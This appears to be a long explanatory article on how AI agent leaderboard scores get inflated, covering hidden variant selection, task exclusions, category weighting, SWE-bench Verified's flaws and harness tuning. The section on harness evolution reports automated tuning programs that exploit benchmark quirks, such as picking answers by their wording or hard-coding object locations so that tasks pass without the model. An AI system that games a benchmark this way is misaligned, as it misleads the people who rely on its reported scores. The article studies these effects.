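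Their stronger objection was to the simulation, which in an earlier version had shown a gain of about 100 points. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, they argue that the simulation mixes real differences between variants with noise from a limited number of votes. They see no problem with real differences, because benchmarks are partly meant to help people find the best model. When they simulated the noise alone, using real Arena data, the gain was only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The gain would shrink further as new visitors voted on the released model.

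The operators are right that the simulation mixes the two. The disagreement about noise is smaller than it looks. In an appendix, Singh and colleagues calculate that a score based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of 6.3 points. They then calculate that choosing the best of 50 identical variants would add 17.7 points, but they approximate c(50) as √(2 ln 50), or about 2.8. The exact value, about 2.25, gives a gain of about 14 points, which is close to Arena's 11.

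Larger gains come mostly from real differences between the variants. Singh and colleagues use the example of variants whose true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points. With that spread, the best of 50 would score about 47 points above the average variant, and about 43 of those points would be real. They had to assume the spread because outsiders don't know how much Meta's variants differed.

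A real advantage on the Arena may not help elsewhere. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test set built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the benefits on other tasks were limited. Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions judged by a model, so the result is weak evidence about human votes on the live site.

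Arena also stressed that it publishes only the score of the model that a provider releases. The programmer Simon Willison objected that a vendor could still test dozens of models, release the best and leave the other scores unpublished. Readers would then lose information about how good the vendor's models usually are. Arena did promise that if more than ten models were tested in parallel before a release, it would mark the released model's score as "provisional" until that model had received 2,000 fresh votes.

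### When more data doesn't remove the noise

Fresh votes reduce the luck in a rating, but they can't correct a grader that consistently favours certain answers. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) estimates how many rating points a developer could gain from noise alone by testing 27 variants and reporting the best. The calculation multiplies c(27) by the standard deviation of the noise in the whole evaluation process. For a model-graded benchmark, that process includes the choice of judge model and the wording of its prompt.

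Messing used 4,676 Arena battles, with a median of only 163 per model, and then projected the results to 3,464 votes per model, the median when a model launches on the Arena:

| Who judges the answers | Gain on the 4,676 battles | Projected gain at 3,464 votes per model |
|---|---|---|
| Human voters | 45 points | 10 points |
| One judge model with one prompt | 56 points | 41 points |
| Average of three judge models with five prompts each | 32 points | 7 points |

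The 10 points for human voters are close to Arena's own estimate. But with a single judge model, most of the potential gain remains even after thousands of battles, because the same judge decides every battle and a variant that happens to suit its quirks keeps its advantage. Averaging over several judges and prompts removes much of that advantage.

The formula for the selection effect also applies to agents, but agent benchmarks mostly lack the protection that fresh votes provide. If a benchmark has 500 fixed tasks, no new evidence arrives after a score is published, so the bias remains until someone runs the agent on new tasks. The search for the best score is also harder to detect. Singh and colleagues could find Meta's variants because the variants appeared on a public website, but a developer can run a public agent benchmark on its own machines.

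Agent developers can also vary the harness. Messing reanalysed 22,198 runs from Terminal-Bench 2.0, covering 17 models in six harnesses. Some models suited particular harnesses better than others, and the variation in scores from this alone had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. A team that found the best of six harnesses for its model could therefore expect to score about 4.4 points more than with an average one (3.5 × c(6), where c(6) = 1.27). That would be a real gain for the combination, but it wouldn't show that the model was better than a rival tested in only one harness.

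The leaderboard's published intervals, which cover only run-to-run variation, did not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing also allowed for variation between tasks and harnesses, the intervals overlapped for all 16.

### How many hidden tries a lead can survive

Readers of a leaderboard rarely know how many configurations a team tried. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (September 2026), Yang and Chen therefore calculate how many hidden tries a team could have made without undermining its published lead.

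Yang and Chen divide the lead over a particular rival by its standard error to get a number z. If the provider made only one try, z must exceed about 1.64 to pass a test with a 5% false-alarm rate. If the provider chose the best of k variants, the threshold must be higher. To account for this, they assume the case in which a false alarm is most likely, where every variant is exactly as good as the rival, and calculate how often the best of the k variants would lead by at least the observed amount. The largest k for which this happens no more than 5% of the time is the maximum number of variants the provider could have tried with the lead still passing the test.

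The number of hidden tries a lead can survive depends on how strongly the hidden variants correlate with one another, so the result is a curve. For example, one point might show that a lead survives 17 hidden tries if every pair of variants correlates at 0.56 or more. The curve doesn't estimate how many tries the provider made.

The correlation between variants matters because near-identical variants give a provider few new chances to be lucky. In Yang and Chen's examples, 27 related variants required the same threshold as 5 to 19 independent ones. Yang and Chen use the lowest correlation between any two variants rather than the average, because a family of near-copies with one very different member has a high average even though that member gives the provider an extra chance.

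It is also easy to measure the wrong correlation. Yang and Chen trained five variants of one small model and tested them on MMLU, which has 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and GSM8K, which has 1,319 maths problems. When they pooled all the questions, the variants' results correlated at 0.90. But the leaderboard they were studying weights each benchmark equally, and the smaller benchmark contributes most of the noise. With the leaderboard's weighting, the correlation between scores was only 0.46. By the formula above, the selection effect at 0.46 is more than twice as large as at 0.90. When they treated whole MMLU subjects, rather than single questions, as the units that vary by chance, the correlation rose to 0.92. The same question arises for an agent benchmark whose tasks come from a few software projects, where the units could be tasks or projects.

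Yang and Chen then audited the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked language models by their average score on six benchmarks. They examined 394 claims that a model was better than the next-ranked model from a different provider. In 391 cases, the lead failed the ordinary test even before any correction for hidden tries, so hidden selection could change the verdict on only the other three. The median z was 0.17. This doesn't mean that models far apart in the ranking are equally good, since neighbours on a crowded leaderboard are bound to have close scores.

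The first-place model had a z of 2.61. After allowing for uncertainty in their estimates, Yang and Chen found that its lead would survive eight hidden tries if the variants correlated at 0.56. It would survive 27 tries, the number of variants found for Meta on Chatbot Arena, only if the correlation was about 0.85 or higher. On a later version of the leaderboard, a lead with a z of 3.01 survived 27 tries under all the main assumptions Yang and Chen tested.

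The same calculation can be applied to the SWE-bench Verified agent leaderboard described earlier, where Claude Opus 5 led DeepSeek V4 Pro by 97.0% to 96.4%. If their scores correlate at 0.5, as rival providers' scores typically did in Yang and Chen's data, z is about 0.75. That lead would fail the test even if each developer had tried only one configuration.

Yang and Chen's guarantee covers only a set of variants fixed before the provider saw any benchmark results. Teams often tune an agent by reading its failures and writing the next prompt in response, and the guarantee doesn't cover variants produced this way.

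### Why ImageNet and Kaggle held up better

The main argument against worrying about selection is that machine-learning researchers have reused test sets for decades, with less harm than many expected. There were early warning signs. Blum and Hardt (2015) noted in *The Ladder* that the forums of Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, had many complaints that public leaderboard scores were higher than final ones. But two large studies in 2019 were more reassuring.

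For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had used heavily for almost ten years. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could. Models' accuracy fell by 11% to 14% on ImageNet and by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10. But the models ranked in almost the same order, and each point of improvement on the old test sets corresponded to more than a point on the new ones.

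Later models lost less accuracy than earlier ones. If reuse had caused the drop, they should have lost the most, because their developers had had more time to tune them to the old images. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 Kaggle competitions. Kaggle splits each test set into a public part, which contestants can use for feedback during the competition, and a private part, which decides the winner. The researchers compared scores on the two parts and found little sign that contestants had tuned their entries to the public part. Even among the best entries, the effect was typically less than 1 percentage point of accuracy.

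*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) shows competitions with much larger gaps between public and private scores, but some were selected because their gaps were the largest. These cases show that the problem can occur, but they don't overturn the finding that it was usually small.

Part of the explanation is that the models resembled one another. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared 66 ImageNet models. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes had been independent, so r was high. Agents built on the same model probably fail many of the same tasks too, so keeping the best of their scores may inflate it somewhat less.

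The large test set also helped. The ImageNet set that most researchers used has 50,000 images, so a model with 75.6% accuracy, the average among those 66 models, has a standard error of only 0.19 points. The best score among 10,000 equally good, independent models would exceed their true accuracy by just 0.7 points on average, so the formula is consistent with the history. For an agent with a 70% success rate, the standard error is more than ten times as large on 500 tasks and about 25 times as large on Terminal-Bench 2.1's 89 tasks.

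The exceptions on Kaggle also included competitions with small test sets. Roelofs and colleagues treated one competition as an outlier partly because its public test set had only 90 examples. Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks. They explained that very small test sets make scores noisier and help contestants work out which examples are in the public part. Another outlier had about 4,000 examples, but they came from only seven people. Similarly, the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from only 12 software projects.

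The Kaggle contestants also knew that a private test would decide the winner, so they had little to gain from tuning their entries to the public part. Many agent leaderboards have no such final test. Developers can often read an agent benchmark's tasks, tests and reference solutions, whereas the Kaggle contestants couldn't see the correct answers in the test set. These differences give good reason to expect more inflation on small public agent benchmarks than on ImageNet or Kaggle, but the 2019 studies didn't test agents, so they can't show how much more.

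Hiding the tasks prevents developers from reading them, but the selection effect remains if people can keep submitting and seeing scores. By 2024, about 10,000 scores had been reported on the same 100 private tasks of the ARC puzzle benchmark, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), and the organisers acknowledged that this risked overfitting.

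## Choosing which tasks are scored

An agent's score is an average over tasks, so a team can change the score without changing the agent. The team can choose which benchmark to report, which part of it to run, which tasks to drop as faulty or unsupported, and how much weight to give each category of task. Testing another prompt means paying for another run, but a team with the results of one full run can try different subsets, exclusions and weights in a spreadsheet.

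### Which benchmark to report

Developers have good reasons to change benchmarks. Old ones become too easy, their answers leak into training data, and a company that sells a coding agent has little reason to report a flight-booking score. But the changes make progress hard to follow. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) examined 57 model cards, the documents that companies publish with new models. Only about a third of the agent results in a card were comparable with those for the same company's previous flagship model. The rest differed in benchmark, version, subset or harness. Dong and colleagues don't treat this as evidence of cherry-picking, because the changes have many causes.

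Developers can raise their reported scores by choosing benchmarks after seeing the results. If two developers run equally good agents on the same ten benchmarks, each agent will lead on about five by luck alone, and each developer can truthfully announce only its wins. Developers can avoid this by fixing the list of benchmarks beforehand and reporting all the results.

Companies also report results on their own private benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, for example, it reported a score of 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", against 68.5% for GPT-5.4 (Ganhotra, 2026, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*). OpenAI gave no results for other companies' models and didn't describe how it had chosen or checked the tasks. Private tasks are less likely to leak into training data, but outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI picked this benchmark because its new model did well on it.

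### Which part of it to run

A "SWE-bench" score can refer to any of several sets of tasks. The original benchmark has 2,294 tasks, Verified has 500, and Lite, a selection that is cheaper to run, has 300. In August 2024, the top score was 20% on the original and 43% on Lite. It can also be unclear which tasks a score covers when a benchmark has both public and hidden tasks, as ARC-AGI-3 does with its puzzle games.

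Evaluators usually run a subset of tasks to save money. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *SWE-bench Verified Mini* uses a random 50 of the 500 Verified tasks, and even this costs a median of $163 per run. A random subset gives the right score on average, but less precisely. For an agent that solves 70% of tasks, the standard error rises from about 2 points on 500 tasks to 6.5 on 50. Verdent, which sells a coding agent, ran some of its comparisons with Claude Code on a random 100 Verified tasks, where the standard error at that solve rate would be about 4.6 points.

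Random selection protects a score only if the team draws the subset once. Suppose an agent has solved 350 of the 500 tasks, and the team draws ten random sets of 50 from these results and publishes the best score. By the selection formula given earlier, the published score will average about 79% instead of 70%. To rule this out, the team can publish the list of tasks before running the agent.

A benchmark's organisers can also choose the most informative tasks. A task that every agent solves, or that none solves, doesn't help rank them. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) therefore proposes keeping only tasks with a past success rate between 30% and 70%. On seven benchmarks, this removed 44% to 70% of the tasks.

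Ndzomga tested this and other ways of choosing tasks by leaving out some agents, selecting tasks using the other agents' results, and predicting how the left-out agents had done on the full benchmark. With the best method for each benchmark, the predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.90 to 0.96, where 1 means the same order. The predicted scores were much less dependable. They explained 90% of the variation in actual scores when one agent was left out at a time, but only 54% when a random fifth were left out. Using the best method for each benchmark raises these figures somewhat. Averaged over all the methods, the rank correlations were 0.85 to 0.91.

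A subset of easier tasks raises most agents' scores together, so it distorts their rankings less than their raw scores. Ndzomga therefore advises organisers to publish rankings rather than raw scores from a reduced set, and to avoid the method when someone needs to know an agent's absolute success rate. In the hardest test, which involved unfamiliar harnesses, even the best methods ordered only about 90% of pairs of agents correctly. The mistakes are probably mostly between agents with similar scores, and those are the comparisons leaderboard readers care about most.

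### Which tasks to drop

A team has good reason to drop a task if its machines can't run it or if the tests reject correct solutions. But dropping tasks can also raise a score considerably. Suppose an agent solves 300 of 500 tasks, or 60%, including 10 of a particular group of 50. If its developer drops those 50, the agent has solved 290 of 450, or 64.4%. In general, if an agent scores p overall and q on a fraction f of the tasks, dropping that fraction changes the score by

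f(p − q) / (1 − f)

Dropping tasks raises an agent's score if it did worse on them than its overall average, and lowers the score if it did better. A rule for dropping tasks that doesn't depend on the agent's results can move the score either way, but developers tend to look for faults in the tasks their agent failed. If they drop only failed tasks, the score can only go up, even if every fault they find is real.

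Audits can have the same blind spot. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes a review of 150 recorded failures on five benchmarks. The review looked for broken tasks and for successes that the grader had marked as failures. Because it covered only recorded failures, it couldn't find failures that the grader had marked as successes. These can be common. Dong and colleagues found that a stricter set of tests for SWE-bench Verified, developed by other researchers, rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing solutions.

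OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, published in April 2025, shows how a developer can report exclusions openly. OpenAI left out 23 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks because their solutions couldn't run on its machines, and GPT-4.1 scored 54.6% on the rest. OpenAI named the 23 tasks and said that the score would be 52.1% if they all counted as failures. By the same arithmetic, it would be 56.7% if GPT-4.1 had solved them all.

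Epoch AI left out 16 tasks, typically because their tests needed internet access or they used incompatible software versions. At least one agent had solved 11 of the 16 in earlier runs on SWE-bench's own board, so most were solvable. Anthropic left out 11 tasks for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but later fixed such problems and used all 500. Exclusions like these are honest, but when two companies drop different tasks, their scores are no longer for quite the same benchmark.

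### How OpenAI came to abandon SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified by filtering tasks from the original SWE-bench (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 tasks, with three people checking each one. OpenAI dropped a task if any of the three found a serious flaw, such as a vague description or a test that rejected valid solutions, which removed 68.3% of the reviewed tasks. The best score for the model GPT-4o was 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new one.

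OpenAI grouped tasks by how long a developer would need to solve them, to check whether its review had removed impossible tasks or just hard ones. If the review had only left a larger share of easy tasks, success rates within each group would have stayed the same, as they did with Lite, for which easier tasks were deliberately chosen. With Verified, success rates rose within the groups, which fits the removal of impossible tasks. However, the check can't distinguish impossible tasks from those that are hard because the request is vague, and programmers often get vague requests. A score on Verified is therefore mainly evidence of how well an agent makes clearly described repairs.

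Other developers adopted the new set. Anthropic said it used Verified because some of the original tasks could not be solved without information missing from the issue, such as the exact wording of an error message. This was a sound reason, and Anthropic hadn't chosen the tasks itself.

Eighteen months later, in February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised others to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in about 82 tasks, which is 59.4% of those audited and 16% of the whole benchmark.

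In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One task's tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the task description, so any solution with a different name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. One task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three faults.

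OpenAI also found contamination. It used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some tasks.

Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.0% on Vals AI's board by September 2026, failing only 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 flawed ones. If all 82 had been impossible, no agent could have scored above about 84%. Claude Opus 5 may have remembered the fixes, guessed the unstated requirements from the rest of the code, or found some tasks easier than the engineers expected. At least one model clearly used its memory. While working on a task whose tests required an unmentioned setting called `edit_only`, GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning that a later version of the software had introduced the setting.

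Reviewers also disagree about how many tasks are broken. Epoch AI examined 40 tasks that the top five agents all failed, and judged 14 invalid. From this it estimated that about 6% of the benchmark was faulty, far less than OpenAI later found. A developer who can choose between such judgements after seeing scores has a lot of freedom over which tasks count.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation five months later. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, researchers working with AI agents judged 27.4% of Pro's 731 public tasks broken, while a separate team of engineers judged 34.1% broken. Some of these tasks were too easy to pass because their tests accepted incomplete solutions. By then the best models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

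The Decoder, a technology news site, suggested that OpenAI might have had a strategic reason to abandon Verified, because contamination can make rivals look better. A developer could gain by dropping a benchmark on which its rivals do well, but the faults OpenAI described are easy to check in the published tests, and OpenAI also reported contamination in its own model.

Ganhotra complains that OpenAI published its conclusions from both audits but not its verdict on each task, so others can't recalculate old scores with the broken tasks removed. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to publish its audit results and to show both the original score and a second score on the cleaner tasks. With both scores public, a developer can't choose to show only the higher one.

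### How to weight the categories

Even when everyone agrees on the tasks, the choice of weights can decide which agent comes first. Suppose a benchmark has 300 web tasks and 200 database tasks:

| | Web tasks (300) | Database tasks (200) | Every task counts equally | Both groups count equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80% | 40% | 64.0% | 60% |
| Agent B | 70% | 52% | 62.8% | 61% |

Agent A solves more tasks, 320 against 314, but agent B has the better average across the two groups. Both calculations are correct. A company whose work is half web and half database tasks should use the group average, and one whose mix of work resembles the benchmark's should use the total. Weights chosen to match a known use are defensible. But if agent B's developer calculates both scores and then decides that groups should count equally, the weighting is another way to raise the score.

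Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, argues that a score needs a stated "estimand", the quantity it is meant to estimate. For agent A, 64.0% estimates success on the benchmark's own mix of tasks, while 60% estimates success on an even mix. To compare two agents, Huang first fixes the mix and the grader, then checks that both agents have attempted every category in the mix, and then calculates the gap between their scores with a 95% interval. Huang calls one agent the winner only if the interval excludes zero and the gap is at least 2 percentage points.

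Huang also calculates how far the weights would have to move before the leader lost its lead, which the paper calls the "sign-flip radius". Write π₀ for the original weights, π for the new ones, and dₓ for the first agent's lead in category x. The radius is the smallest possible value of

Σ |πₓ − π₀ₓ|, subject to Σ πₓdₓ ≤ 0

In the example above, A leads by 10 points on web tasks and trails by 12 on database tasks. The two agents tie when the weight on web tasks drops from 60% to 12/22, or about 54.5%. The web weight falls by about 0.055 and the database weight rises by the same amount, so the radius is about 0.11. If A led in both groups, no change of weights could put B ahead, and the radius would be infinite. The radius measures how easily reweighting can erase a lead, but not how likely the lead is to be due to chance.

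Huang applied the method to 134 agents on SWE-bench Verified, giving each of the 12 software projects equal weight. This changed one agent's score by 12.0 points. An agent built on Claude 4.5 Opus fell from 79.2% to 76.8%, while one built on Doubao-Seed-Code fell only from 78.8% to 78.0% and took first place. The two agents' uncertainty intervals overlapped almost completely.

The ten agents with the highest original scores form 45 pairs, which Huang sorted as follows:

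- 5 pairs were "stable", meaning that one agent was clearly better and the change of weights didn't undermine the result.
- 1 pair was "target-sensitive", meaning that the gap was clear but depended substantially on the weights.
- 39 pairs were "underpowered", meaning that the interval included zero or the gap was below 2 points.

These intervals suit a reader who chose one pair in advance. Someone who searches all 45 pairs for a winner has 45 chances to mistake luck for a real difference. When Huang widened the intervals to allow for this, no pair had a clear winner.

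Reweighting changed the gap by at least 2 points in 31 of the 45 pairs, but the results were usually too noisy to show whether the new order was better than the old one. Weighting projects equally adds noise, because a project with few tasks counts as much as one with many. The intervals for the two leading agents were about 15 points wide, roughly twice what the ordinary formula gives for 500 tasks. This extra noise isn't the main reason so few pairs had a winner, because Dong and colleagues kept the ordinary weights in their own analysis of the top ten in September 2026 and found no significant difference in any of the 45 pairs.

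On other benchmarks, the weights mattered less or the data were incomplete. All 66 pairwise comparisons among the top 12 agents on the Open Agent leaderboard were stable. In AgentRewardBench, a collection of web-browsing runs, one of the four agents had never attempted the visual tasks, so no weighting that included those tasks could rank all four. The ranking there also depended on the grader, as human experts put Claude 3.7 Sonnet first but a judge model put GPT-4o first.

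### When more tasks don't help

If 39 of 45 pairs are too close to call, the obvious remedy is to add tasks. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, find that this works for some claims but not for others. They analysed 30,859 runs from 22 benchmarks to estimate how reliably each benchmark ranks models. Their measure of reliability runs from 0 to 1, and for one benchmark with n tasks and h harnesses it is

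M / (M + T/n + H/h + E/(n·h))

Here M, T, H and E are variances. M is how much the models truly differ, T is how much their results depend on which tasks they get, H is how much their results depend on which harness each model gets, and E is the remaining noise. Adding tasks shrinks T/n and E/(n·h) but leaves H/h unchanged. If M and H are equal and there are two harnesses, reliability cannot exceed 1/(1 + ½), or about 0.67, however many tasks there are.

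Hardy and colleagues calculated that adding unlimited similar tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.097 on any of the nine benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. On Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark with 300 tasks, reliability would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153. These estimates are rough because most of the benchmarks had only two or three harnesses.

When Hardy and colleagues instead ranked fixed combinations of model and harness, reliability was already 0.935 or more on all nine. Ranking a whole field of strong and weak agents is much easier than separating ten that score within a few points of each other, so this is consistent with Huang's results. Hardy and colleagues therefore recommend recalculating reliability whenever the set of competitors changes. Someone choosing between two finished agents can still benefit from more tasks, while someone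 comparing the underlying models may do better to add harnesses.

For claims about agent work in general, varying the tasks helps more than adding to them. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the estimated reliability of model rankings from 0.44 to 0.75. Running about 14 tasks per benchmark would cost $8,144 and give a reliability of 0.71, while running all the tasks would cost more than $47,000. A ranking pooled across benchmarks also agreed better with four outside benchmarks than a simple average of scores did, although three of those comparisons covered only six or seven models. Someone still has to decide which benchmarks to pool and how much each one counts.

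### What a pass or fail leaves out

Another way to separate agents with similar scores is to get more information from each task, because a pass-or-fail score treats a near miss and a complete failure alike. In *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a benchmark of research tasks, runs that scored zero passed between 52% and 66% of the individual checks on average, depending on the agent.

Pass/fail scoring treats a bare pass and an outstanding one alike. Dong and colleagues studied ALE-Bench, which consists of 40 programming contests. When they counted a contest as passed if the agent beat the median human, five models passed 39 of the 40 and the top ten were statistically tied. The contest scores from the same runs separated those ten into three groups. Raising the pass mark to the level of the contest winner separated the newest models into two groups, but 89% of the older models then failed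 every contest.

They therefore propose a graded score. If J is the quantity that matters, such as speed, a valid solution scores

log(J / J_base) / log(J_ref / J_base)

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 3. J_base is a simple baseline and J_ref is a strong reference solution. If the reference is four times as fast as the baseline, an agent that doubles the speed scores 0.5, one that matches the reference scores 1, and one that makes the program sixteen times as fast scores 2. An invalid solution scores 0.

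Dong and colleagues also reran 13 Terminal-Bench tasks whose tests measure a quantity and then discard it. Three models tied on passes. On one task, which rewards faster code, all of their runs passed, but Claude Opus 5's median speedup was 10.9-fold, compared with 1.3-fold for the other two models, which was about the same as the reference solution's.

Graded scores help mainly when the best agents already pass almost everything. On MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, pass-or-fail results separated the top models, and the graded score separated them slightly less well. Many tasks also have no natural quantity to grade. Only 18 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 compare a quantity with a threshold, and Dong and colleagues found no such tasks in a sample of 30 from SWE-bench Verified.

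Partial credit also lets developers choose between scoring rules. *EverydayBench* (2026), which tests agents on everyday digital work, gives each run a percentage score and passes it if it reaches 85% and meets a minimum standard. GPT-6 Sol in the harness Qwen Code ranks 17th of the 19 configurations on the main leaderboard by average score, but 8th by pass rate. Its developer could truthfully report either position from the same runs.

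## Tuning the prompt and the harness

Once a team has settled which tasks count, it can still raise its score by changing the agent. The prompt and the harness are the easiest parts to change because the team doesn't have to train a new model. Some changes make the agent better at the work in general, while others only fit it to the benchmark's tasks, and the score alone doesn't show which kind the team has made.

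### Tuning by hand

A developer writes a prompt, runs the agent on the tasks and reads the transcripts of the failures. Suppose the agent solves 300 of 500 programming tasks, and in many of the failures it submitted a repair without running the program's tests. The developer adds a line telling it to run them and reruns all 500 tasks. The agent now solves 318, so the developer keeps the line. The next line lowers the score to 311, so the developer deletes it. After twenty rounds, the developer has chosen among about twenty versions by their scores on the same tasks.

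This isn't quite the same as picking the best of twenty prompts written in advance. The selection effect described earlier comes from luck, whereas a developer who reads the failures writes each new version to fix those particular tasks. The score can therefore rise by much more than luck would allow. How much of the rise carries over to new tasks depends on what the developer wrote, as these invented instructions for a coding agent show:

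| Instruction | Where it helps |
|---|---|
| Run the program's tests before submitting | Most programming work |
| Don't rename functions, because the grader's tests may call them | Benchmarks with fixed tests |
| In this project, start the tests with `runtests.py` | One project's tasks |
| If the issue mentions time zones, look in `dates.py` first | One or two tasks |

Customers would want the advice about running tests, but the hint about time zones comes close to giving away an answer. The line about renaming is harder to judge because it prevents some unfair failures, but a customer may well want a function renamed.

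Task-specific knowledge can also get into a harness by accident. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $1,000 testing a harness that came with TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark, before an automated check of the logs revealed that some of the worked examples it gave the model were tasks from the test itself. The researchers discarded all of that harness's results.

### When a program does the tuning

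Developers increasingly leave this work to a program, a practice known as harness evolution. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, describe the usual loop:

1. The model attempts every task in a "search set" with the current harness.
2. A second model, the proposer, reads the transcripts and scores and writes several new versions of the prompt or the harness code.
3. The program runs each new version on the search set and saves the results.
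4. After a fixed number of rounds of proposing and running, the program keeps the version with the highest score.

Ding and colleagues wanted to know what the gains from this loop consist of. For each tuned harness, they built two more versions for comparison. One was the original harness with as much computing as the tuned one used, for example by running it ten times and taking a majority vote. The other was the tuned harness without its shortcuts, which an AI agent looked for and a human reviewer checked. Writing S for the score on the search set, they divided the gain into three parts:

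- extra computing = S(original with more computing) − S(original)
- overfitting = S(tuned) − S(tuned without shortcuts)
- remainder = S(tuned without shortcuts) − S(original with more computing)

On LiveMath, a set of multiple-choice questions about research mathematics, tuning the harness for one small model raised its score by 51 percentage points, or 18 more of the 35 questions used for tuning. By the study's method, 14 of those 18 came from overfitting, 2 from extra computing and 2 from other causes. In 21 of the 35 questions, one option stated that another option was correct but that a stronger result could be proven, and this option was always the right answer. All three tuning programs in the study found the pattern. One wrote code to find the option by its wording, and another told the model to choose it without solving the problem.

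The most extreme case was on ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household tasks. The harness for the smallest model grew from 66 lines of code to 503, including a table of the likely locations of 47 kinds of object. The harness solved every search task without calling the model, so its 100% score did not measure the model's ability.

Across the 21 cases with a statistically significant gain, overfitting explained an average of 54% of the gain and extra computing explained 14%. The 54% depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks, because 13 of the 21 cases used LiveMath or ALFWorld. Ding and colleagues detected overfitting in only one of the five cases on SWE-bench Verified, where it explained 23% of the gain. But they could remove only the shortcuts they had found, so the rest of the gain is an upper limit on real improvement.

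### How far the harness moves a score

Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs with 9 models on 9 benchmarks for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), one of the largest public comparisons of harnesses. On some benchmarks, they ran each model in both a harness built for that benchmark and their own general harness. The specialised harness did better for 9 of 12 model settings on CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, and for 11 of 12 on SWE-bench Verified Mini.

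Some of the differences between harnesses were large. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, OpenAI's o4-mini at low reasoning effort solved 54% of the tasks in the specialised harness and 6% in the general one. Claude Opus 4.1 solved 54% and 42%. The two models therefore tied in the specialised harness but were 36 points apart in the general one. Even with only 50 tasks, chance can't plausibly explain o4-mini's 48-point gap.

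Changing the harness can also reverse a ranking. On Online Mind2Web, GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 by 42.3% to 36.7% with the SeeAct harness, but lost by 32.0% to 40.0% with Browser-Use. A company that wanted either model to win could have picked the harness that favoured it.

Reasoning effort is another setting that people can tune. HAL's detailed results include 36 comparisons, in which higher effort lowered accuracy in 17, made no difference in 4 and raised it in 15. The paper's abstract slightly overstates this by reporting that higher effort reduced accuracy in most cases, which is true of 21 comparisons only if ties are counted. The changes ranged from a fall of 22 points for Claude Opus 4.1 on TAU-bench to a rise of 27 points for o4-mini on a set of programming-contest problems. Because the effect was inconsistent, a team that tries both settings on each benchmark and reports the better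 result will often get a higher score.

### Checking a well-known gap

HAL's *GAIA Benchmark* page lists two scores for Claude Opus 4 on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and other tools. The model scored 64.9% in HAL's general harness with high reasoning effort, and 57.6% in a harness called Open Deep Research without high reasoning effort. People often use these scores to illustrate the effect of harnesses, and TinyFish's *what a benchmark score actually contains* attributes the gap entirely to the harness, even though the reasoning setting also changed.

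HAL's pages for *Claude Opus 4 (May 2025)* and *Claude Opus 4.1 High (August 2025)* allow comparisons with the same reasoning setting:

| Model and reasoning setting | Open Deep Research | HAL's general harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, default | 57.6% | 30.3% |
| Claude Opus 4, high | no result | 64.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, high | 25.5% | 68.5% |

At the default setting, the gap for Opus 4 is 27 points instead of 7, and it favours the other harness. For Opus 4.1 at high effort, the general harness leads by 43 points. The popular example is therefore wrong about both the size and the direction of the effect, although the effect is real.

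Each GAIA score comes from one run of 165 questions, with a standard error of up to about 4 points, so gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance. A technical fault is harder to rule out. Kapoor and colleagues warn that when an agent exceeds a provider's request limit, it may fail silently and be marked wrong on a question it never properly attempted.

### Whether specialised harnesses are worth it

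HAL's results suggest that agents need a benchmark-specific harness to do well. *The Open Agent Leaderboard* suggests otherwise, after comparing five general agents on six benchmarks without tuning the agents for any of them. On most benchmarks, its best general agent matched or beat the top specialised system on the benchmark's own leaderboard.

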